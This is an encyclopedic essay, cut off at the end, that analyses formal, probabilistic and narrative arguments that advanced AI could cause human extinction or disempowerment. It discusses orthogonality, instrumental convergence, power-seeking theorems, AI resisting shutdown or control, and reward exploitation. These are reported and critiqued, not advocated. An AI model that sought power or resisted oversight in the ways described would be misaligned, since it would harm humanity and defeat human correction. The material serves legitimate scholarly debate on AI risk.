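# Formal and Narrative Arguments for Catastrophic Risk from Advanced AI

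## What counts as a formal or a narrative argument, and how the dispute arose

Many researchers and writers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could bring about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as lasting disempowerment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) traces this worry to 1951, when Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote that "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

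People who hold this view argue for it in different ways. Some number their premises and draw a conclusion. Some prove theorems or build economic models, and others break the catastrophe into stages and multiply the probabilities. Others tell parables or write scenarios, which describe sequences of future events that the author presents as possible or likely. Critics complain that the stories are used in place of evidence. Defenders reply that nobody should expect a clear-cut proof about an event without precedent. The dispute became public in the spring of 2023, when a philosopher and an economist each asked the people most worried about AI to state their case more formally.

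### How strong a conclusion?

"AI could cause an existential catastrophe", "AI probably will" and "AI almost certainly will" are different claims, and they need different amounts of argument.

In 2021, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon wrote out what they took to be the standard argument. It concludes that "Superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity" (quoted in Häggström 2021, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*). A superintelligent system far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The conclusion says only that a catastrophe could happen, so supporting it requires describing a way for the catastrophe to happen and showing that its probability is not negligible. For many readers, a chance of one in a hundred would be enough.

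Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, goes further and concludes that early artificial general intelligence (AGI) will "very likely" kill all humans. Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. By AGI Bensinger means, roughly, AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as people do, and "early" means within five years of its invention. Defending this conclusion requires explaining why precautions will usually fail, not just showing that they can.

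Bensinger's colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put a near-certain version into the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a conditional, so they don't have to show that anyone will build superintelligence, but they do have to rule out almost every good outcome if someone does. If a critic established a 20% chance that ordinary training would give such a system tolerable goals, the near-certain claim would fail, while the "could" claim would be unaffected and the "probably" claim might well survive. Near-certainty is also a minority view among people who worry about AI. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, describes most people in AI safety, including himself, as "uncertain and confused".

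### Misalignment, orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Most of the arguments draw on the same few concepts, including misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. This definition includes mild cases. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the case for catastrophe, points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. An argument for catastrophe needs something much worse, such as a system that sees little wrong with permanently taking power away from humanity.

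The orthogonality thesis is the claim that any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of a highly intelligent system that computes decimals of π and never comes to think the project dumb. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis, which is close to David Hume's view that reason serves our ends and does not choose them. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) contrasts Bostrom and Hume with Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, who hoped that the capacity to reason about means might also bring moral insight.

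Bostrom also hedged the thesis with the words "more or less". It can be read strongly, to mean that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, or weakly, to mean that nearly every pairing is possible in at least one environment. Both readings are claims about possibility, so the thesis implies that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, but not that people are likely to build a system with bad ones.

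Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means, such as survival, resources and power. A machine that computes π and a machine that looks for a cancer cure would both do better with more computers, and neither could continue its work if someone switched it off. Thorstad thinks that writers on the subject conflate several claims. One is that power would help with most goals, and a stronger one is that many intelligent agents would actually seek it. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that they would seek power to such an extent that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too.

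Bensinger, on the other side of the dispute, also writes that showing some instrumental convergence is not enough, and that a wide variety of goals must favour killing all humans when the opportunity comes. The two sides therefore agree on what the argument must show, but disagree about whether anyone has shown it.

### Deductive, probabilistic and narrative arguments

A deductive argument is one whose author means the conclusion to follow from the premises with certainty. Here is a short one:

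1. Any AI system that can overcome all human resistance, and whose goals conflict with human survival, could wipe out humanity.
2. Someone will build such a system.
3. Therefore, someone will build a system that could wipe out humanity.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if true premises would guarantee its conclusion, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The argument above is valid, since nobody can accept lines 1 and 2 and consistently deny line 3. Whether it is also sound depends on whether lines 1 and 2 are true, and almost all the disagreement is about line 2.

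In a probabilistic argument, the author assigns probabilities to claims or events and computes how likely the conclusion is. Suppose (the numbers are invented) there is a 50% chance that someone this century will build a system able to overcome all human resistance, and a 10% chance that, if someone does, its goals conflict with human survival. The 10% is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or a 5% chance that someone builds such a system and its goals conflict with human survival. The multiplication is as certain as any deduction, but the conclusion now includes the doubt about the premises, and a critic will ask where the 50% and the 10% came from.

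A narrative argument is a story, parable or extended metaphor from which the reader has to infer something about the real world. In one example, which Thorstad quotes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It reads all the biomedical literature within hours, and within weeks it has given tumours to every living human being, because running trials on everyone is the fastest way to find the cure. The reader is meant to infer roughly what is in line 3, that someone could build a machine able to destroy us while it did what we asked. Russell's story has no numbered premises, but it still relies on the premises that the system can reach everybody, that nobody manages to stop it, and that it follows the request literally and ignores its purpose.

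Olmos (2013), in *Narration as argument*, distinguishes core narratives, which describe the facts under discussion and persuade by their own plausibility, from secondary narratives, which a speaker inserts as an analogy or an example. A lawyer's account of the night of the crime is a core narrative, and the Good Samaritan is a secondary one. A scenario of the next ten years of AI is close to the lawyer's account, since the author wants the reader to find that course of events believable. The events of a parable never have to happen, so its argument depends on whether the analogy holds.

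Scholars dispute whether a story can be an argument at all. *Review of Narration as Argument, edited by Paula Olmos* (Dosser, 2020) goes through the main doubts. Tone Kvernbekk objects that storytellers construct their stories with hindsight, so they do not really lead an audience from premises to a conclusion. Trudy Govier and Lowell Ayers question whether stories give good reasons for what they advocate. On the other side, Olmos notes that physicists also rely on stories, such as the one about a passenger in an elevator that illustrates the equivalence of gravitational and inertial mass. But she adds that a thought experiment is not automatically an argument, and that scientists usually put an explicit argument next to it. It seems right to treat stories about AI the same way, by asking what argument a reader can get out of the story and whether that argument is good.

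### What "rigour" can mean

People call an argument formal when its author writes out the premises and steps, usually in numbered sentences or mathematics. They often call the same argument rigorous, which causes confusion because "rigour" can mean explicit premises, correct inference, or evidence for the premises, and an argument can have any of these without the others.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an argument that every toaster can travel through time, because every toaster is made of gold and anything made of gold can travel through time. The premises are explicit and the conclusion follows from them, but there is no evidence for any of it. Another of its examples has the opposite fault: every pope lives at the Vatican, and John Paul II lives there, so he must be a pope. While he was alive, the premises and conclusion were all true, but the conclusion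 did not follow from the premises, since the same reasoning would show that anyone else who lived there was a pope.

An invalid argument can look valid if a key word changes its meaning from one premise to the next. Müller and Cannon argued that the standard argument for AI risk has this flaw because the word "intelligence" is ambiguous in it. Häggström replied that both premises need only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. They could have this exchange because someone had written the premises down.

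A story can also come with evidence. In one experiment, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. This is good evidence that training can produce goals nobody intended, but weak evidence for a catastrophe. Thorstad objects that many such examples depend on very simple systems.

Evidence can also bear on a story's unstated premise. Thorstad gave Russell's cancer instruction to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was already far from the best available, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the assumption that an advanced system would be too literal-minded to see what people meant. It counts for less against the fear that a system might understand what people meant and not care. Bensinger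 insists on this difference, arguing that the hard part is getting a system to act on human values rather than to understand them.

Engineers use a format called a safety case, in which the developer states claims about a system's safety, gives the arguments for them, lists the supporting evidence, and looks for "defeaters", the conditions under which an argument would fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the method and reports a criticism by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who thinks it encourages confirmation bias because developers look for evidence that the system is safe. Someone writing a case for catastrophe could show the same bias by looking for evidence of danger.

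### Two requests in 2023

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote, "This is the year extinction risk from AI went mainstream", pointing to leading publications, 10 Downing Street and a White House strategy document. Outsiders were now reading arguments that had developed over two decades on specialist blogs and forums, and some could not identify what the argument was.

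The philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter whether there was "a canonical source for 'the argument for AGI ruin'", "preferably laid out as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion". His request, which Bensinger reproduces, was neutral about whether such an argument existed or was any good. Yudkowsky answered him, and Erhardt (2023), in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, judged that the two had partly talked past each other. Yudkowsky kept pointing to lists of relevant considerations, and Chalmers replied that he could see plenty of those but "no clear central chain of reasoning". Chalmers then suggested a formulation himself and also asked for canonical cases for the individual premises. Bensinger answered that the real reason people expect ruin "isn't a crisp deductive argument" but an update on many lines of evidence, though he wrote out a numbered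 argument anyway.

The economist Tyler Cowen wanted something other than a list of premises. In March 2023, his post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, had recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He thought that arguing at length about the future makes people gloomier whatever the facts, because destruction is easier to describe than how everything might fit together. He also mocked nine-part arguments built on eight new concepts from an old forum.

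In an April post on Marginal Revolution, *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself*, Cowen reported asking GPT-4 for the leading attempt to publish a canonical paper on AGI risk in a refereed science journal, with "a formal model or calibration of some sort", showing that the risk is fairly high. The answer listed a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, with the caveat that neither quite fit. Cowen took this to mean that there was no such paper. He had also asked a number of people who ought to know, and one of them answered "zero". He wrote that if the chance of catastrophe were 99%, 80%, or even 30%, "some kind of modeled demonstration of the basic mechanics" ought to be possible.

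A chatbot's reply is poor evidence about what a literature contains, although Cowen did say that such models tend to invent references rather than say there are none. Alexander Turner and colleagues had already published formal theorems about power-seeking in refereed conference proceedings in 2021, but these don't estimate how likely a catastrophe is, which is what Cowen wanted. He wrote, "Now none of this means the claims about extreme risk are wrong", but invited young readers to consider what they would infer from a similar gap in any other field's literature.

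Cowen repeated the challenge on the EconTalk podcast episode *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 15 May 2023. He said that COVID and climate change both have models that anyone can inspect, like or dislike, and test against data, whereas for AI "there isn't a single model done". Several people later offered him models.

Many people treated the two requests as the same. A valid argument from premises that hardly anyone believes would have the structure Chalmers asked for. Cowen asked for a model, but if every parameter were made up, we would still learn little from it, even if it were explicit and correctly computed. This is presumably why he talked about calibration and data. Refereeing is a separate demand because it is a way of checking work, not a property of the argument. The comparison with COVID is also limited, since epidemiologists could fit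 their models to earlier epidemics and nobody has data on a previous takeover by machines. That makes calibration hard, but people making the argument should still write down their assumptions.

Other critics drew a harsher conclusion than Cowen did. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's position as numbered premises, including that claims without testable hypotheses or predictive models are religious speculation, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. But even if nobody has yet given a good argument for catastrophe, catastrophe could still happen, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Cowen separated the question of whether the argument is good from whether its conclusion is true, and he has never doubted that AI will matter. According to a Cato Institute discussion, in 2026 he and hundreds of economists, AI researchers and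 technology figures signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.

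## Deductive arguments with numbered premises

People seldom state their whole argument when they talk about AI risk. *Why They Disagree* breaks down arguments by speakers such as the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, and finds a median of five premises behind each conclusion. In 76% of cases, the speaker left at least one premise unstated. Numbering the premises makes such gaps easier to see, and several writers have set out the case for catastrophe this way since 2021. Their conclusions range from the claim that superintelligent AI poses a risk to the claim that humanity will lose control of its future by 2100.

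### The standard argument and the word "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstructed an argument that they found in Bostrom, Russell and others:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

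They think lines 1 and 2 are both true on a charitable reading, but that the two readings use different notions of intelligence. Line 1 is about general intelligence, an ability like ours, but greater, across virtually every domain. Line 2, the orthogonality thesis, is about instrumental intelligence alone.

If both lines are about general intelligence, line 2 becomes doubtful, because humans are generally intelligent and they sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revision. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide that the goal isn't worth pursuing. If both lines are about instrumental intelligence, line 1 becomes doubtful. A chess program finds superb moves but has no information about anything outside the board, and to become dangerous it would have to work out that it could also win by securing its electricity supply or killing its opponent. Müller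 and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. They see no reason why an AI system that can consider electricity and murder couldn't also consider whether winning matters.

They illustrate this with an imaginary Go program. In the standard argument, the program can work out that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently cannot work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. They call this limit on what it can think arbitrary.

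Häggström replied that the program could have all of these thoughts. Considering a claim is different from accepting it, and greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "killing all humans is bad" means that killing them leads to fewer wins at Go, the claim is false and the program will reject it. If it means that killing them reduces the world's happiness, the program can agree and carry on, because it does not care about happiness. A commenter made the same point in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a thread on the forum LessWrong where Müller and Cannon had invited criticism, writing that agents can consider whatever ideas they like, "but that doesn't mean they'll be moved by them".

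Häggström also explained why such a system would rarely change its final goal. An AI system whose goal is to make paperclips, when considering whether to protect ecosystems instead, could only judge the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so the system would keep its goal. The exceptions are odd bargaining situations. If a more powerful AI system threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first one switched to protecting ecosystems, and offered a huge number of paperclips in return, switching would be the best way to get paperclips.

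This seems to me a good answer to the charge of ambiguity, since everything the dangerous chess program does outside the chessboard still serves its goal of winning at chess. But it assumes that the agent has a single final goal and judges everything else by it. One commenter in the LessWrong thread objected that such arguments cover only systems with an explicit and stable utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a score), which people don't seem to have. Häggström admits to "a bit of circularity" here. The assumption would fail if objective moral truths existed, every sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled an agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Even if all three are true, the moral truth might not favour us. If only pleasure matters, for example, a moral superintelligence might replace human beings with something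 that feels more of it.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) draws on biology to argue against orthogonality. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario separates intelligence from values, whereas evolved organisms learn what they need to survive and flourish, so their intelligence comes with values built in. This may be true of organisms, but values that help a learner flourish need not include concern for anyone else, so an AI system of this kind could still be dangerous to us.

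### From "can" to "probably"

Even if "intelligence" keeps one meaning throughout, it is unclear how much the standard argument establishes. According to line 2, any intelligence *can* go with any goals. Häggström reads "risk" in line 3 as any probability above zero, so the chance that objective moral truths would restrain a superintelligence lowers the risk without refuting the conclusion. This reading makes the conclusion easy to defend, but the conclusion would then be true even if the risk were one in a billion. Häggström puts the risk over the next hundred years at around 10%, a figure that cannot be derived from lines 1 and 2.

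*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people worried about AI treat a possibility as a likelihood. Bostrom's original point was only that an artificial mind need not care about cooperation or its reputation the way a social animal does, which doesn't show that it probably won't.

Line 1 has a similar problem, since it says that humans *would* not control a superintelligence. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that most people who worry about AI believe only that humans might not. In reply, the paper's side conceded that "definitely out of human control" was perhaps not required, in which case "the argument has a different shape". With "might" in line 1 and "can" in line 2, both premises are easier to accept, but concluding that catastrophe is likely then requires further premises about what developers will do and what training will produce.

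### Bensinger's five premises

Bensinger's *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* supplies premises of this kind. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. AGI systems that understand their situation, and don't value human survival for its own sake, will want to kill everyone if they can.
2. AGI systems won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. Developers will make early AGI systems capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone.
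4. If breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination very probably won't arrive before AGI, then, given 1 to 3, early AGI will very probably kill everyone.
5. Such breakthroughs very probably won't arrive in time.
6. Therefore, early AGI will very probably kill everyone.

Lines 1 to 3 each hold only "as a strong default, absent alignment breakthroughs", and line 3 also assumes no breakthrough in coordination. Bensinger calls the argument "pseudo-deductive" and offers it as a way to organise discussion, so that critics can say which premise they want to examine. This is useful, but it also means that refuting a premise might not change the mind of anyone who reached the conclusion for other reasons.

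Bensinger distinguishes two meanings of "by default". The first is what happens if developers make no effort to give AGI good goals or to restrain it. Bensinger argues that the result would be a dangerous system, because most goals that don't include human welfare favour killing humans once this is easy and reliable, since humans are potential threats and use resources. The second is what happens when careful people try hard to prevent this and fail, which Bensinger calls "the much stronger claim". The argument depends on this stronger claim, since developers do try.

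One piece of support for it is that MIRI researchers tried and failed to write down a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown. Bensinger adds that human values are complicated, that training a system to avoid dangerous topics would be brittle, and that people will have little time, since AGI might kill everyone within five years of its invention. Bensinger does not think safe AGI is impossible, only that it looks too hard to build in that time with anything like present understanding. These are reasons to expect difficulty, but the step from "very difficult" to "will very probably fail" is a forecast about a research field and does not follow from any definition or theorem.

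### When premises are only very likely

A valid argument carries certainty from premises to conclusion, but it doesn't carry "very likely" in the same way. Call the probability that a claim is false its uncertainty. In a valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties:

P(conclusion false) ≤ P(premise 1 false) + P(premise 2 false) + … + P(premise n false)

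If all the premises of a valid argument are true, its conclusion must be true, so whenever the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is never greater than the sum of each premise's probability of being false. The probability that the conclusion is false therefore can't exceed that sum.

If five premises are each 90% likely to be true, their chances of being false add up to 5 × 10% = 50%, so the argument guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 50% likely. The chance that all five premises hold is this low if, out of ten equally likely futures, each premise fails in a different one, leaving only five in which they all hold. If the premises are independent, they all hold with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If they all fail in the same future, the figure is 90%. To guarantee that the conclusion is at least 90% likely, however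 the premises are related, each of the five would need to be 98% likely.

Bensinger's line 4 is in effect a claim about this arithmetic. Suppose that "strong default" and "very likely" both mean 90%. If no breakthrough comes, there is at least a 70% chance that lines 1 to 3 all hold. There is a 90% chance that no breakthrough comes, so the chance that all four claims hold is at least 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, or about 66% if lines 1 to 3 are independent. That is an appalling chance of extinction, but it is well below the 90% that "very likely" meant in the premises. To reach 90%, Bensinger needs to be about 97.5% sure of each claim, and may well be. A reader who finds each premise convincing but is less sure than that should conclude that ruin is more likely than not, which is weaker than line 6.

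These figures are lower bounds, because the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. Joseph Carlsmith makes this point about his premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), and also warns that using very few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. A premise that combines four claims will seldom deserve a probability of 90%, even though an argument with two premises at 90% each looks stronger than one with five.

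### Erhardt's version for analytic philosophers

Erhardt's reconstruction, written after Chalmers's exchange with Yudkowsky, has sixteen numbered lines and tries to explain why an AI system would end up with bad goals in the first place. It assumes that AI systems have utility functions, and that a powerful system will push the world a long way towards whatever its own function scores highly. The central part runs roughly as follows:

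1. Most possible utility functions are hostile to human values.
2. If so, an unreliable method of choosing one will most likely choose a hostile one.
3. Developers will use gradient descent to give AI systems their utility functions.
4. Gradient descent is an unreliable method of doing this.
5. Therefore, developers will most likely give AI a utility function hostile to human values.

Gradient descent is the standard method of training a neural network, which adjusts the network's internal numbers little by little to reduce its errors.

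The weak point is line 2, because a method can be unreliable without being random. A poor archer often misses the bull's-eye, but the arrows still tend to land near the target, even though most places an arrow could land are far from it. Line 2 is plausible if training picks more or less evenly from all possible goals. But if training usually produces something close to what developers wanted, the number of horrible goals that are possible in principle hardly matters, and defenders of the argument have to show that near misses are also deadly.

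"Hostile" is also ambiguous. Erhardt supports line 1 by noting that resources are limited and that having more of them usually helps satisfy a utility function, so any two different functions compete. In this sense, two neighbours who want the same parking space have hostile utility functions. But line 5 matters only if "hostile" means something like "incompatible with human survival". The earlier assumption about powerful systems is supposed to close this gap, since an agent that could take everything and wanted to maximise one thing would leave nothing for humans. The argument then also requires that the system maximise without restraint.

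Erhardt supports the claim that gradient descent is unreliable with an analogy to natural selection, which optimised our ancestors for passing on their genes but left humans caring about various other things that used to go along with it. The analogy is some evidence, but arguments from analogy aren't deductive, and Erhardt says that not all of the steps are valid. The numbered version is still better than a list of considerations, because a critic can point to "most possible" and "unreliable" and ask how the two are connected.

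### Dung's argument for disempowerment by 2100

The philosopher Leonard Dung published a more ambitious argument in 2024. Its conclusion is that AI *will* permanently disempower humanity by 2100, by which Dung means that humans will no longer be able to determine their own future, much as chimpanzees cannot determine theirs. An AI system is "capable" of this if it would succeed whenever it tried. In outline:

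1. By 2100, humanity will be able to build an AI system capable of disempowering it.
2. If humanity can build such systems by then, somebody will.
3. If somebody does, at least one of these systems will be misaligned.
4. If so, at least one misaligned system of this kind will try to disempower humanity.
5. If such a system tries, it will succeed.
6. Therefore, AI will disempower humanity by 2100.

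The argument is clearly valid, and Dung states the step from "can build" to "will build" on a separate line. The reasons for line 2 are money, military competition and the spread of technology. New algorithms are hard to keep secret and computing power gets cheaper, so once one laboratory can build such a system, many states and companies, and eventually private citizens, will be able to follow. Dung thinks nuclear weapons were easier to restrain because they need large visible projects, add little to economic growth and are obviously dangerous. The number of builders also supports line 3, because every one of them would have to get alignment right on the first attempt. Humanity could not correct a mistake after losing power.

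Line 5 is true by definition, since "capable" means that the system would succeed if it tried. This makes the earlier lines harder to defend. Dung's main reason for line 1 is that humans dominate other mammals through superior cognition, so an AI system with enough of an advantage over us could dominate us "under normal conditions". That supports a decent chance of success, but the definition requires success whenever the system tries. If many governments and companies own powerful AI systems, a misaligned one has to defeat the other systems as well as the humans. Having more builders makes it more likely that somebody builds a misaligned system, but may also make it less likely that this system could defeat everyone else. Dung discusses the hope that aligned AI would protect us, and thinks it rests on too many optimistic assumptions, such as that the first developer to build powerful AI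 will act responsibly.

There is also a gap between lines 3 and 4. Dung uses "misaligned" in its usual sense, which includes mild cases, and supports line 3 with examples of systems that exploited badly specified rewards or failed to carry a goal over to new situations. These examples make it very plausible that some powerful system will be misaligned in this broad sense. Line 4 requires a system that would take over the world. To support it, Dung relies on instrumental convergence, which, as Thorstad argues, is easier to establish in its weak forms than in the strong form a takeover requires.

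Dung invites readers to assign their own probabilities to the premises and treat the product as a lower bound. Because each line after the first is conditional on the one before, readers can multiply the probabilities without assuming independence. Assigning 90% to each of lines 1 to 4 gives 66%. Assigning 70% to each gives 24%, which is too low to support the claim that AI *will* disempower humanity but high enough to be a serious concern.

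### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, use only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "destroy" they mean extinction, near-extinction or a loss of human autonomy, but not a mere loss of political control, within the next few thousand years. They focus on how each premise could be false, and call each way a survival story. The first premise could be false because the science is too hard (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). The second could be false because powerful systems have no goal that leads them to destroy us (alignment), or because people reliably detect and disable the ones that do (oversight).

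They then raise difficulties for each story:

- Against a technical plateau, they point to steady gains from more computing power, and add that millions of merely human-level systems running the economy and the weapons could be dangerous enough.
- A ban would have to overcome commercial temptation and international rivalry, though they think that a serious accident might bring one about, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the age of airships.
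- Alignment has to contend with competition for scarce resources and with human attempts to control AI systems, which would give those systems a reason to resist.
- Oversight has to work almost perfectly for a very long time, and it passes through fallible people and fallible switches.

The last difficulty is largely due to the time frame. If AI had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the chance over a thousand years would be 63%. Their figures therefore cannot be compared with a forecast for 2100.

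To get a probability of doom, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each layer of protection fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They do this for several imaginary people, whose confidence in each layer is as follows:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
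| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They also imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of success, and they report a chance of roughly 24% to 81% that all four layers fail. The lower figure should be 32%, which is 75% multiplied by itself for four layers. A fifth layer would bring it to 24%.

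The inputs are illustrative, so the table mostly shows how much the answer depends on them. Cappelen and colleagues go further and conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in the survival stories to rule out a significant risk. That depends on what counts as significant. Someone who gives each layer a 68% chance gets a probability of doom of about 1%. Confidence of 68% isn't extreme, but many people would find a 1% risk alarming.

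They say their approach shifts the burden of proof, since sceptics now have to explain how humanity survives and can no longer just call the stories of destruction speculative. This is a fair request, but sceptics don't have to pick one survival story. Moderate confidence in several is enough, because only one has to come true.

### Svarc's defence of alignment

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues have given no strong reason to doubt the alignment story. Cappelen and colleagues had argued that companies will build AI workers to promote some people's interests over others', and that this will bring AI systems into conflict with humans. Svarc replies that nation-states also pursue long-term goals, favour their own citizens and fight with foreigners, but nobody would infer from this alone that they will destroy humanity. Nation-states might do so over a few thousand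 years, but an argument for that conclusion would need a mechanism, such as one involving nuclear weapons and the people in charge of them.

Svarc's second objection is to the use of instrumental convergence. A father needs some money and power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always seek more. To threaten the alignment story, Cappelen and colleagues need the claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI system's best option all things considered is to pursue power even if doing so destroys humanity. Svarc finds no defence of this claim in their paper. The gap is similar to the one between lines 3 and 4 of Dung's argument, and Bensinger also admits that ordinary instrumental convergence isn't enough.

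The remaining dispute is about evidence. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, will keep powerful systems safe. They cite a paper on models that learn the wrong goal and a Google DeepMind list of almost a hundred alignment failures. Svarc replies that half of the listed failures are older than the technique, and that one of the paper's examples is a model that asks a needless question before doing a sum. The complaint is fair, although Svarc agrees that more worrying examples exist and could support a better argument.

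Svarc doesn't show that alignment will succeed, and says that all claims about the psychology of future AI systems are speculative. But if the moderate optimist in the table raised the chance of alignment from 50% to 90% and changed nothing else, the probability of doom would fall from 6.25% to 1.25%.

### Formal arguments for reassurance

Critics of the claim that AI poses an existential risk have mostly made their case in interviews and opinion pieces, and their arguments also deserve to be set out in numbered premises. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) does this for three of them. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, so the paper isn't written from a neutral position, but readers can check the premises for themselves.

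The Distraction Argument has two premises. The first is that talk about existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to the future. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts people from AI's current harms. The conclusion is that it does distract people from those harms. The argument is valid, but Swoboda and colleagues dispute its factual claims. They think that ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry, and they note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one about catastrophic risk. A few examples aren't enough to determine how much distraction there is, and Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some. Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that catastrophe is less likely.

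The Argument from Human Frailty starts from the premise that AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness, greed or poor regulation. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk, and there are other good reasons to reduce them. The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues question what counts as a failing. Several research teams might each act sensibly, but somebody could combine their results into something dangerous. A defender can answer that poor coordination is also a failing, but then practically every technological harm is due to human failing, and the premise no longer helps anyone decide what to do. People might still have to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

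The third argument lists checkpoints at which humans could intervene. They could decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of the resources it needs, keep it away from weapons, shut it down, or avoid a fully automated economy. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the shortest version when he wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is "don't build one". The argument concludes that humans can prevent the catastrophe. It doesn't follow that they will, so the gap between "can" and "will" now weakens the case against catastrophe. Dung's second premise is that commercial and military incentives will keep people from stopping.

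Swoboda and colleagues think that the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists are the least promising, because it could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it and find resources without human help. This follows fairly easily from their definition of a superintelligence as something that far exceeds humans in planning and persuasion, just as Dung's fifth premise follows from the meaning of "capable". It remains open whether anyone will build such a system, and whether people would get a useful warning before they did.

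If five checkpoints each had an independent 50% chance of working, all five would fail about 3% of the time. But if the same commercial pressure, or the same very persuasive machine, could defeat all five together, the chance that they all fail could be as high as 50%. Anyone who is reassured by the number of checkpoints therefore has to argue that they would fail for different reasons.

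## Mathematical theorems and economic models

The arguments by Dung and by Cappelen and colleagues both depend on the claim that many different AI systems would seek power, but neither proves it. Several researchers have tried to prove versions of this claim mathematically, and others have answered Cowen with economic models. A correct proof shows that its conclusion follows from its assumptions, but real AI systems may not satisfy those assumptions, and the conclusion may be weaker than an argument for catastrophe requires.

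### Agents that take resources from regions

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published one of the earliest results of this kind in 2015. Thorstad (2024) describes their model in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. A superintelligent agent acts in a universe made up of a finite number of regions. At each time step, it chooses an action for every region and decides how many resources to spend there. Spending may yield new resources, which the agent can then use anywhere. The agent assigns a utility to each possible state of each region and tries to maximise the sum of these utilities over all regions and time steps.

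A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that always gives back the resources the agent puts in and sometimes yields more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about cheap lunches:

1. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, it can add an affordable cheap lunch there to an optimal plan, and the plan will still be optimal.
2. If it is indifferent to the region, and a cheap lunch there would let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without one, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region.
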